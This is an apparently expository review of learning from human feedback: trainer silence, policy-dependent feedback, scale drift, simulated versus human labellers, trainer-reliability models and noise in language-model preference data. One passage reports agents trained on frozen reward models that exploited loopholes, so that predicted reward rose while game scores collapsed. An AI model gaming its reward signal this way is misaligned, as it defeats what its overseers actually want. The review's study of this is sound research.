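Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of moves (ε = 0.05) and the agent assigns a 50% chance that its last move was correct. A reward-focused trainer might stay silent after 10% of the moves she judges correct (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of those she judges wrong (μ₋ = 0.9). Allowing for her errors, she is silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of wrong ones, so her silence lowers the agent's estimate to 14%. For a punishment-focused trainer with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence raises it to 86%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence leaves it at 50%.

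The SABL algorithm makes this calculation using a trainer strategy that the programmer chooses in advance. A variant, I-SABL, infers the trainer's strategy during training. If explicit feedback has already shown the right move in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent there and use that frequency to interpret her silence elsewhere.

In the first volunteer study, agents with SABL learned the whole task correctly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a simplified relative of TAMER that averages feedback as numbers. Both algorithms ignored silence, SABL because it assumed a balanced trainer, so the gain must come from other differences between them. For example, SABL counted only the last keypress for each move, which let people correct a slip. The second study is the better test of silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%,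 although only 26 people completed any training.

Misinterpreting a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. In a simulated grid world with a reward-focused trainer, SABL took an average of 65 steps to identify the right policy when it assumed the correct training strategy, and I-SABL took 69. SABL took 153 steps when it assumed a balanced trainer. It failed in most runs when it assumed a punishment-focused one, because the trainer stayed silent after each mistake and SABL counted the silence as approval. By comparison, people made few errors when they gave explicit feedback, which was wrong about 8.5% of the time among the volunteers and 3.4% in the first paid study.

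### Feedback that depends on how good the agent already is

The volunteer who let early mistakes pass was judging the dog against what she expected from a beginner. If many trainers do this, TAMER's assumption of a fixed H is wrong.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog. Trainers had to teach it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing a green area. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers compared people's feedback on the first step of that round, on a slider from −50 to 50:

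| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a step from a given square if the dog had been bad, and criticised the same step if the dog had been alright or good. The gap in feedback between the bad and alright groups is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment on human judgement.

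MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the average value of what the agent usually does in s. Suppose the robot on the three-by-three board can choose between routes of four, six and eight moves, worth −4, −6 and −8. If it usually takes the eight-move route, the six-move route has an advantage of −6 − (−8) = +2 and deserves praise. Once the robot has learned the four-move route, the six-move route has an advantage of −2 and the four-move route has an advantage of 0, so a trainer who follows this rule stops praising the four-move route when it has become a habit.

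The data only partly fit this. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3, and they were no harsher on the good dog that got worse. They may have lost patience with a dog that ignored their feedback for two rounds, or they may have compared its path with the best path as well as with its own earlier ones. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

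COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, skips the reward model and lets feedback change the policy directly. If π is the probability of the action the agent took, θ the policy's parameters and α the learning rate, each piece of feedback f changes θ by

α · f · (∇π / π)

where ∇π is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. In the simplest case, one parameter controls the choice between "up" and "right", and the two start out equally likely. With α = 0.2, one +1 for "up" raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.525, and a −1 lowers it to about 0.475. Feedback of zero leaves the policy alone, so it does not matter if the trainer falls silent once she is satisfied.

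If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. It also works with a generous trainer. If she adds the same bonus to her feedback for "up" and for "right", the bonus pushes the policy towards "up" half the time and equally far towards "right" the other half, so it cancels out on average. The same bonus can stop an agent that sums feedback from ever reaching its goal.

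TAMER can unlearn a correct action when the trainer's praise fades. Suppose she teaches a robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward key five times, so that the prediction for staying is 5 and the prediction for the next best action is 4.5. Later she presses the key once to confirm that staying is still right. TAMER treats this as a value of 1 for staying, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the prediction falls to 4.2. This is below 4.5, so her praise causes the robot to move away. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently on a real robot. COACH avoids it because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

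The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and only three of them with TAMER. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used the techniques that COACH was designed for, so this result doesn't show how well COACH would do with 50 untrained people, some of whom give the same praise from start to finish.

### Uneven use of the scale

A trainer's standards can also change while the agent stays the same. To measure this, Yu and colleagues had 90 Mechanical Turk workers judge 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then judge the same 100 clips again. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

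The first group gave a clip the same label both times in 76.3% of cases, whereas random choices between "good" and "bad" would match half the time. If every judgement had the same independent chance of a slip, that chance would be about 14%. The second group gave exactly the same score in only 25.2% of cases, but came within one point in 58.2% and within two points in 77.7%. The lenient two-point margin only partly explains the last figure, since random scores would come that close about 40% of the time.

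Many people's standards also drifted. By the researchers' threshold, 48 of the 90 workers were more generous the second time and 26 were stricter, although the robot did the same things. Workers also used the scale differently from one another. On average, a worker's scores had a significantly different distribution from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for good-or-bad labels. This test compares how often people used each number, so it can find a difference between two workers even if they ranked every clip in the same order.

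For a TAMER agent, the zero point of the scale matters until it has feedback on every action. The generous trainer gives 9 for a good move and 6 for a bad one. If the programmer subtracts 5 to make the middle of the scale zero, a bad move earns +1. The agent predicts 0 for moves that nobody has judged yet, so it will choose the bad move over one of those.

Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY, finds the dividing line for each trainer separately:

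1. It splits her first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. It puts each new score into whichever group makes the two groups differ more, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to shift the values of one group to turn it into the other.
3. It gives the score a weight that depends on where it lies in its group. Scores on the far side from the other group count for more, and scores between the two groups count for less.
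4. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves outlying scores from one group to the other to reduce the overlap.

For the generous trainer, 9 becomes positive and 6 negative. For a strict one who gives 5 and 2, the 5 becomes positive.

The researchers trained one TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot, where the environment reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY earned on average 5.12 more reward than agents trained on the raw scores and 4.99 more than agents trained with a fixed cut-off at 5. All three methods used the same people's scores, so better trainers can't account for these gains. STEADY agents also earned 4.22 more than agents trained on good-or-bad labels, but those labels came from other people, so differences between trainers could explain some of that gap. STEADY only divides and reweights one person's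 scores, so it does not help if that person gives high scores to the wrong behaviour.

### Changing what the trainer sees

I-SABL, COACH and STEADY all adapt the algorithm to people, but another approach is to influence how people train. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues tried this with 51 people who trained Tetris agents online for up to a week. Some saw a bar chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game. Others saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, calculated from how much the current board differed from boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. A control group saw neither chart.

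| | Control | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | – | +220% | +128% |
| Pieces played in training | – | +565% | +274% |
| Feedback given | – | +165% | +390% |
| Lines per game afterwards | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts made people train longer and give more feedback, and all the increases were statistically significant except the 274% one (p = 0.076). Agents trained by the performance group cleared 34% more lines than the control group's, and those trained by the uncertainty group cleared 30% fewer, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.27 and 0.24). The abstract still describes the 34% difference as an increase in performance.

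More feedback did not always produce a better agent. The performance group gave less than half as much feedback per piece as the control group, and the uncertainty group gave about 30% more. Li and colleagues suggest that people tried to improve whatever their chart showed. Any feedback on an unfamiliar board shortened the uncertainty bar, whether or not it helped the agent play. Consistent with this, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider variety of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, where the researchers thought feedback would help little.

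### Teaching people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), try to make people's choices match the algorithm's assumptions. The usual formula for comparisons assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward, which the paper calls partial return. But people may instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play.

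On the three-by-three board, a clip in which the robot takes three steps towards the water and a clip in which it goes up, down and up again both have a partial return of −3, so the formula predicts that people will pick each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 2, because the step down uses one move and makes another necessary. A regret model with β = 1 predicts that people will pick the first clip 88% of the time, which seems much closer to what people watching would do.

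The researchers taught people a delivery game with known rewards for coins, roadblocks and the destination, then asked them to compare short clips. They tried three ways to push people towards one model or the other. First, they showed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, which is impossible in practice because it requires a known reward function. Second, they trained people to calculate one of these quantities and use it. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

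| Intervention | Target model | People (control group) | Did choices fit the target better? | Were the learned reward functions better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Partial return | 39 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Values on screen | Regret | 43 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
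| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 (10) | No difference | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 (9) | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 (9) | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column shows a judgement, based on learning curves, of how often a reward function led to near-optimal play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that all the training interventions improved the learned reward functions, but one is marked as worse in their own results, which they attribute to difficulty recovering rewards from partial return. They suspect that training for regret did not carry over to the new game because it tired people. There was also less to gain, because untrained people's choices in that game already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return.

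Changing the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects are the least predictable. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to steer people towards a third model significantly shifted their choices towards the regret model instead.

The evidence for training and for new questions is weaker than the p-values make it look, because the tests compare hundreds of individual choices from only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded many people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. In the first training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

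Someone taught to add up the rewards in a clip will give answers that fit the partial-return model better, but those answers may no longer reflect what she cares about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they do not try to alter a person's reward function, only how she uses it to choose between clips. Their experiments cannot confirm that they achieve this aim for people's own values, because every participant worked from a reward function that the researchers had just taught, which gave them a known answer to recover. A trainer who compares chatbot answers brings her own standard, and nobody can check whether the training changed it.

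Even if a trainer's standard stays the same, the question she is asked determines which part of it the agent learns from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. A trainer asked about outcomes will prefer a clip of someone winning, but if asked about decisions, she will prefer a clip of someone who kept their money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answers and having the algorithm learn from each kind using the model that fits it.

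## Experiments with simulated trainers

When an agent learns badly from a person, the cause could be accidental errors in the feedback, an unusual feedback strategy, a different goal or random variation in the learning algorithm, and the agent's score alone doesn't show which. Many researchers therefore replace the person with a simulated trainer, a program that calculates feedback from the true reward or from a policy that already performs well. They then add as much error as they want to study. They can also train a hundred agents with the same simulated trainer, which averages out the random variation in the learning algorithm.

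Simulation also takes much less human time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used up to 6,800 comparisons to train one agent to play one game, which would take a person about nine hours at the 750 comparisons an hour they assumed. They tested nine games with several methods and amounts of feedback. In most of their experiments, a program chose between clips according to the game's own reward.

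### How much wrong advice an agent can tolerate

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that wipes both halves of a table and has to move a cup out of the way. The robot earns 1 point for finishing and loses 1 for a mistake that ends the attempt, such as wiping the side where the cup stands. It loses 0.01 for any other step. The trainer is a second agent that has already learned the task. It tells the learner which action to take instead of scoring the learner's actions. Cruz and colleagues varied how often the trainer gives advice, how often the advice is right (its consistency, C), and how often the learner follows it (its obedience).

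When the trainer gave advice a quarter of the time and was 75% consistent, learners did not do significantly better than learners without a trainer. At 80% consistency they still did about as well as learners without a trainer, but at 95% they did about as well as learners with perfect advice. A fairly small increase in consistency therefore made a large difference to how much the trainer helped.

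A rough calculation suggests why the threshold is so high. These learners took a random action 10% of the time. With seven actions and one right action in each state, an experienced learner that has mastered the task is right about 91% of the time. Advice that is right 75% of the time helps a beginner, which is right one time in seven, but makes an experienced learner worse. The shortest solution takes 13 actions, and an experienced learner completes all 13 without an error in 31% of attempts. If it follows the trainer's advice at a quarter of its steps, this rate falls to 17% when the advice is right 75% of the time and rises to 42% when the advice is always right.

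Giving advice more often did not make up for its lower quality. At 75% consistency, learners tended to earn slightly less reward as the trainer gave advice more often. When the advice was poor, learners that followed only a quarter of it did much better than fully obedient ones. With perfect advice, these less obedient learners still earned far more than learners without a trainer. Cruz and colleagues suggest that obedience should fall as the learner gains experience. This fits Knox and Stone's result with Mountain Car, where two of the best ways to use a model of the trainer's feedback reduced its influence over time.

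The errors in these tests were random, but the same study also shows what can happen when a trainer's errors cluster in particular situations. Cruz and colleagues let 100 agents learn the task alone, then picked possible trainers from among them. One, a "specialist", nearly always took the shortest route and collected 333 points over its 3,000 training episodes. Another, a "polymath", had explored both possible routes about equally and collected −13. Learners advised by the specialist did only slightly better than learners without a trainer, while those advised by the polymath learned faster and ended up with more reward. The specialist had never visited some of the states, so its advice there was close to arbitrary, and learners need advice when they have strayed from the shortest route. The study used a single agent of each type, so this comparison is only weak evidence about specialists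 in general.

### Less accurate reward models, similar policies

Wrong advice leads directly to a wrong action. A wrong label first has to change a reward model, and many labels shape that model together. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested how much errors matter in that case, on ten tasks that ranged from running robots to motorway driving. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

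- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations
- comparisons of two such groups

For each kind, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 items and then trained a policy on that model without any further feedback.

To simulate errors in comparisons, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the total reward of each clip and recorded a preference for the clip with the higher noisy total. This mostly affects comparisons between clips with similar totals. If the noise on each total is normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, two clips that are 5 points apart swap order 36% of the time, and two that are 50 points apart only 0.02% of the time. They acknowledge that this may understate human error, because people also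 misclick or misunderstand when the difference is obvious. Their noisy demonstrations are even less realistic, because they added noise to an expert's recorded states and actions, whereas a clumsy human demonstrator would have ended up in different situations.

As the noise increased, the reward models' predictions generally correlated less well with the true reward. The correlation fell more for models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions. Yet the policies often earned about as much reward as before. Moderate noise even improved some of them, especially those trained on corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from fitting tiny differences between clips. Each noise level had only three runs, so some of these improvements may be due to chance. Policies for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, were more sensitive to noise than policies for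 Hopper, a one-legged jumper. For HalfCheetah, the paper's main text describes feedback as fairly susceptible to noise, but its appendix lists the task among the more robust ones.

Even without noise, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the policy performed. In a task with a simulated humanoid, policies came close to the experts' scores although the reward model's correlation with the true reward was low. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the policies still fell well short of the experts. A policy depends on which behaviour the reward model scores highest, and a correlation across all clips does not measure that directly.

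The policies probably withstood random errors partly because these largely average out over 10,000 items. The learning algorithm also rescales all rewards to a standard size in some tasks, which probably helped by reversing some of the shrinkage that random errors cause. The result is good evidence that a policy can tolerate many random errors on close judgments, but it provides little evidence about errors that repeat in the same situations.

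A policy can also fail when the labels contain no errors. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs with a simulated trainer and used them to train new agents. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They exploited loopholes in the reward model, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. During the original training, fresh labels had closed such loopholes as they appeared.

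### Simulated labels against human ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had contractors label clips from Atari games to train agents, and repeated the training with synthetic labels calculated from the true reward. In most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers give three possible reasons why human labels sometimes did worse: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and they worked at an uneven pace, so labels were concentrated on a narrow range of situations. They did not test these explanations separately.

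Mistakes alone could explain a good part of the gap. If every label has the same chance e of being wrong, then under the theory of random flips a learner should need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. Going from 3,300 to 5,500 labels is a 67% increase, which corresponds to a mistake rate of about 11%. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their own contractors, which would raise the number of labels needed by 23% to 56%.

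Ibarz and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes alone by adding them to synthetic labels. Mistake rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze exploration game, probably because the player rarely scores. If one clip in 50 contains any points, for example, only about 4% of pairs (270 out of 6,800) have a better and a worse clip, and the correct label for the rest is a tie. If a 5% mistake rate also turns ties into preferences, it adds about 330 false preferences, more than the number of true ones.

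Random mistakes cannot explain all the differences between the contractors and the program, because the contractors' labels also produced clearly worse agents in Breakout and Pong, where such mistakes had little effect. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the contractors trying to coach the agent. The contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. These are systematic errors if the score is the goal, though the contractors may have had a different idea of good play.

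Coaching can also help, which is probably why the contractors' labels produced a better agent than the synthetic ones did in Beamrider, a shooting game. Christiano and colleagues found the same in the racing game Enduro. An agent that explored at random seldom overtook another car and so had little to learn from, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. A program that compares scores and adds random mistakes doesn't reproduce the harmful or helpful effects of coaching.

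The Atari comparison has some weaknesses. Each game and amount of feedback had only one run with human labels, but three with synthetic labels. The contractors' labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 rounds of training, while the program labelled clips after every round, so some of the gap may be due to delay. Ibarz and colleagues also compared the reward model from the only human run with the one from the most successful synthetic run. This favours the synthetic labels, because the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean even if the two kinds of label are equally good.

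A perfectly consistent program also shows only which clip is better, not by how much. It gives the same label when two clips earn 10 and 11 points as when they earn 10 and 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of the difference can be estimated from how often a person picks the wrong clip, but a trainer who never errs provides no such information. Ibarz and colleagues think this partly explains why the agent never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface in Seaquest, since the labels didn't show how much more this was worth than shooting enemies.

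*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared crowdsourced and synthetic labels on three tasks in which a simulated body stands, walks or runs. The two kinds of label could produce similar policies without agreeing closely. Human labels led to better policies early in training, but synthetic labels led to better ones at the end. Training only on the pairs that people agreed about did not improve the policies much. Metcalf and colleagues consider simulated trainers good enough for developing and comparing methods. That seems fair, but a method that handles simulated errors may not handle the errors of real people.

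### Turning signals into probabilities

If a trainer's mistake rate matters this much, an agent should account for it. Policy shaping does this with the Advise formula, which follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose an action is either right or wrong, with even odds at the start, and the trainer labels it correctly with probability C each time, independently of her other labels. She has called it right p times and wrong n times. If the action is right, the probability of this record is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ. The probability that the action is right is therefore

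Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ / [Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ + (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ]

Dividing the top and bottom by Cⁿ(1 − C)ⁿ, and writing d for p − n, gives

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

A lead of two signals makes an action 94% likely to be right when C = 0.8, but only 60% likely when C = 0.55. To reach 95%, the agent needs a lead of three signals from a trainer with C = 0.8 and 15 from one with C = 0.55.

Only the difference between the two counts matters, so a record of 2 to 0 gives the same probability as a record of 12 to 10. This is correct if the agent knows the trainer's accuracy, C. But a trainer who splits 12 to 10 on the same action has been right about it at most 55% of the time, which suggests she is unreliable. An agent that still assumes C = 0.8 will be far too confident.

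The agent then multiplies the probabilities based on the trainer's feedback by those based on its own experience. Suppose there are two actions, and from its own experience the agent would choose "up" with a probability of 0.4 and "left" with 0.6. If a trainer with C = 0.8 approves of "up" once, the ratio of "up" to "left" becomes 0.4 × 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.2, so the agent now chooses "up" with a probability of 0.73.

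### Checking trainers against the environment reward

Advise needs to know C in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it for each trainer while the agent learns, by comparing her signals with what the agent has found out from the environment reward. For a given action in a given state, their algorithm starts with C = 0.5 and repeats two steps:

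1. It calculates the probability P that the action is the best one, from the agent's own policy and from the trainer's signals at the current value of C.
2. It sets C to the share of her signals that it expects to be correct: P times the number of "right" signals plus 1 − P times the number of "wrong" ones, divided by the total.

Suppose a trainer has labeled "up" as right eight times and as wrong twice, and there is only one other action. If the agent's own experience makes "up" 90% likely to be best, the new value of C is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2)/10 = 0.74. In the next round P is almost 1, and C settles at 0.8. If the agent's experience makes "up" only 10% likely to be best, the same labels give a C of 0.26 and then 0.2, which suggests an adversarial trainer, whose labels are usually wrong.

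If the agent starts by giving each action a 50% chance of being good, C stays at 0.5, because eight approvals out of ten could come from a good trainer judging a good action or from an adversary judging a bad one. The agent can tell the two apart only by using the environment reward.

The algorithm averages these estimates into one value of C per trainer, giving more weight to states with more feedback and to states where the agent's value estimates are large. The value estimates start at zero, so their size roughly indicates experience. Each approval then changes the log-odds that an action is right by ln(C/(1 − C)), which is 2.2 for a trainer with C = 0.9 and 0.2 for one with C = 0.55. One signal from the better trainer therefore has about as much effect as eleven from the other. At C = 0.2 the change is −1.4, so the trainer's approval counts against an action as strongly as approval at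 C = 0.8 counts for it.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of C all converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than both an agent without trainers and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with a single trainer, a trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, and fixing C at a wrong value severely impaired learning.

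The method only works if the agent receives an environment reward, which many tasks lack. It also treats a difference in goals as unreliability. A trainer who wants the robot to inspect all nine squares will disapprove of moves that the environment rewards, so her estimated C falls, and if it drops below 0.5 the agent starts to do the opposite of what she asks. Yamagata and colleagues recognise that a low estimate may mean that the problem is the reward function and not the trainer, but someone still has to work out which it is.

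### Calibrating a single trainer

For comparisons, the rationality parameter β plays the same role as C. Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so estimating β requires some comparisons between clips whose rewards are known. If a trainer picks the better clip 73% of the time when the clips are 2 points apart, then β = ln(0.73/0.27)/2, or about 0.5. Even with a hundred such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.72.

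Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, argue for fitting the rationality level β to data separately for each type of feedback instead of using a default. Doing so improved the learned rewards in simulations and in a study with people, even when people's choices were also systematically biased. Ghosal and colleagues warn especially against overestimating β.

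Under this formula, an agent that overestimates β gives each vote too much weight. Suppose the agent is deciding whether A is 2 points better than B or 2 points worse. If the true β is 0.5, one vote for B should change the odds by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7. An agent that assumes β = 5 changes them by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. One mistake on an easy pair can then outweigh many correct answers about closer pairs.

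He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, do something similar for live feedback. The I-SABL algorithm assumes that a trainer means to reward only the best action. He and colleagues assume instead that she approves of near misses too, with probability

μ · exp(−x²/2σ²)

where x is the distance between the agent's action and the one she prefers, μ is her highest rate of approval, and σ measures how forgiving she is. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, she approves of the preferred action 90% of the time, of its neighbour 55% of the time, and of the next one along 12% of the time. With σ = 3, the last two figures are 85% and 72%. The algorithm alternates between working out which action she prefers and adjusting σ to fit her record.

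They tried this with 40 students, who taught a lamp how bright to be for reading, watching videos and talking. The method took an average of six rounds of feedback per situation, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. When the students set the brightness themselves, they needed 7.9 adjustments, because they had to try similar levels to find the one they liked. In simulations, the method also beat I-SABL with trainers whose approval rates did not follow the formula, as long as the best action was the most likely to receive approval and the least likely to receive criticism.

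This condition always holds for the lamp, because the best brightness is whatever the user prefers. It fails when the trainer mistakes the shiny tile for water. By fitting σ, the agent then learns how forgiving she is of errors measured from the wrong square.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A trust model called MTIRL, which Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, designed for several trainers, uses neither an environment reward nor known answers. It judges each trainer by whether she agrees with the others. Her trust score is

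(a + 1)/(a + b + 2)

where a grows when she sides with the group's verdict and b grows when she does not. A newcomer has a score of 0.5. Each time the agent acts, the system goes through these steps:

1. It asks the trainers whether the action was the best one.
2. It calculates the probability that "yes" is correct in two ways. One is the share of total trust behind "yes". The other is a Bayesian formula like that of Advise, with the trust scores in place of C. The system relies mainly on the share of trust while it knows little about the trainers, and shifts to the Bayesian formula as their records grow.
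3. It adopts the likelier answer as the reward. Its confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, and it adds this number to a for everyone who gave the winning answer and to b for everyone else.

When a situation recurs, the system queries the trainers again with a probability of one minus its confidence, and otherwise reuses their earlier votes.

Suppose three new trainers vote two to one. The majority has two thirds of the trust, so the confidence is 0.33. Afterwards the two who agreed each have a trust score of 0.57, and the dissenter has 0.43. If they split the same way again, the scores become 0.64 and 0.36. The Bayesian formula treats a trainer with a score below 0.5 as an adversary, so it counts the dissenter's "no" as evidence for "yes".

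Guo and colleagues tested the voting part with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About five trainers answered each question. The method was more accurate than majority voting, trust-weighted voting or the Bayesian formula alone in almost all conditions. Majority voting was slightly better when all the trainers were equally reliable and less than 75% accurate, since there were no differences in reliability to learn. In a grid world, agents with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average got about 90% of the way to the best policy, compared with about 70% for agents with a single trainer.

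These trainers made their mistakes independently, which is why the group did better than its members. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half the trainers do better than chance, but this is not enough to protect the system from shared mistakes. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and all five trainers answer them correctly. The other 20% are misleading, like the shiny tile, and four of the trainers make the same mistake on every one of them. The fifth is always right. All five do far better than chance overall, so the assumption holds:

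| | Accuracy | Agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four trainers who share a mistake | 80% | 100% |
| Fifth trainer | 100% | 80% |

The system therefore gives its lowest trust score to the only trainer who is never wrong. It adopts the wrong answer to every misleading question, and its confidence in those answers approaches 1 as the four trainers' scores rise. It then rarely uses its safeguard of asking again, and asking the same trainers again would not help.

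Knowing each trainer's true accuracy would not solve this either, because the Advise formula treats one mistake shared by four trainers as four independent pieces of evidence. With C correctly set to 0.8 for each of the four and 0.99 for the fifth, the formula still gives the wrong answer to a misleading question a probability of 72%. The agent can overrule the trainers only if it has enough of its own experience in that situation. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states, which would help if the agent could identify the misleading ones.

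When there is no environment reward, developers can test trainers by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. In this example, four of the trainers would get about one in five of these questions wrong, and the fifth would get none wrong. But if only one question in a hundred is misleading, there is an 82% chance that 20 randomly chosen test questions will include no misleading ones, and all five trainers will then look equally good.

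## Evidence from language-model preference data

Most chatbot answers have no environment reward R. If a user asks where to find help for ageing parents who keep falling, and a trainer marks one of two answers as better, researchers have no score to check her choice against. Some requests do come with a check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. For the rest, researchers can't grade a trainer by total environment reward or use direct distances such as EPIC, which also need R.

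Developers of language models usually pool many people's labels to train one policy, whereas each TAMER trainer taught a separate agent. The pooled policy doesn't show how individual trainers differ, so researchers have to look for those differences in the labels.

### Substitutes for a score

Agreement between trainers is the easiest substitute for a direct measure of their accuracy. If two trainers each pick the better answer with probability C, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², which is 68% at C = 0.8. But two careful trainers also agree 68% of the time if they want different things and so prefer different answers in 32% of comparisons. Trainers who share a blind spot agree more often than the formula predicts from their accuracy.

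Asking the same trainer the same question again measures within-trainer noise separately from the differences between people. It doesn't reveal errors that the trainer repeats, so someone who always picks the longer answer, however bad it is, would appear perfectly consistent.

Held-out accuracy, the share of labels kept out of training that a reward model predicts correctly, can be higher for a worse model. Suppose trainers favour a worse answer on 15% of pairs because it is longer, and also choose the answer they did not intend on a random 10% of all pairs. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly matches 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78% of the labels, while one that has learned the trainers' bias towards length matches 90%.

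Finally, researchers can use a stronger reward model in place of R. They label the data with it, add errors, and grade the resulting policy by the stronger model's scores. As with other simulated trainers, they know exactly which labels are wrong. But the stronger model usually learned from people too, and researchers end up treating its mistakes as correct. Using a large chatbot as the judge has the same weakness.

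A good result on one proxy measure may not carry over to another. Pan and colleagues, whose method leaves out labels that clash with those of similar answers, deliberately flipped some training labels in a safety dataset and tested on unflipped ones. Their method raised the share of variance that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. They then trained two language models with the rewards and had a third, DeepSeek-V3, judge how safe the answers were. On three safety tests, scores were between 1 and 5 points out of 100 higher than with ordinary training. This improvement may be real, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the rise in explained variance, and it depends on how DeepSeek-V3 judges safety.

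### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent trainers in two datasets. For PRISM, released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had judged and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant on 36.7%.

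These figures depend heavily on how "similar" is defined. The researchers used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. The measure compared only the prompts, although people in PRISM were scoring the answers.

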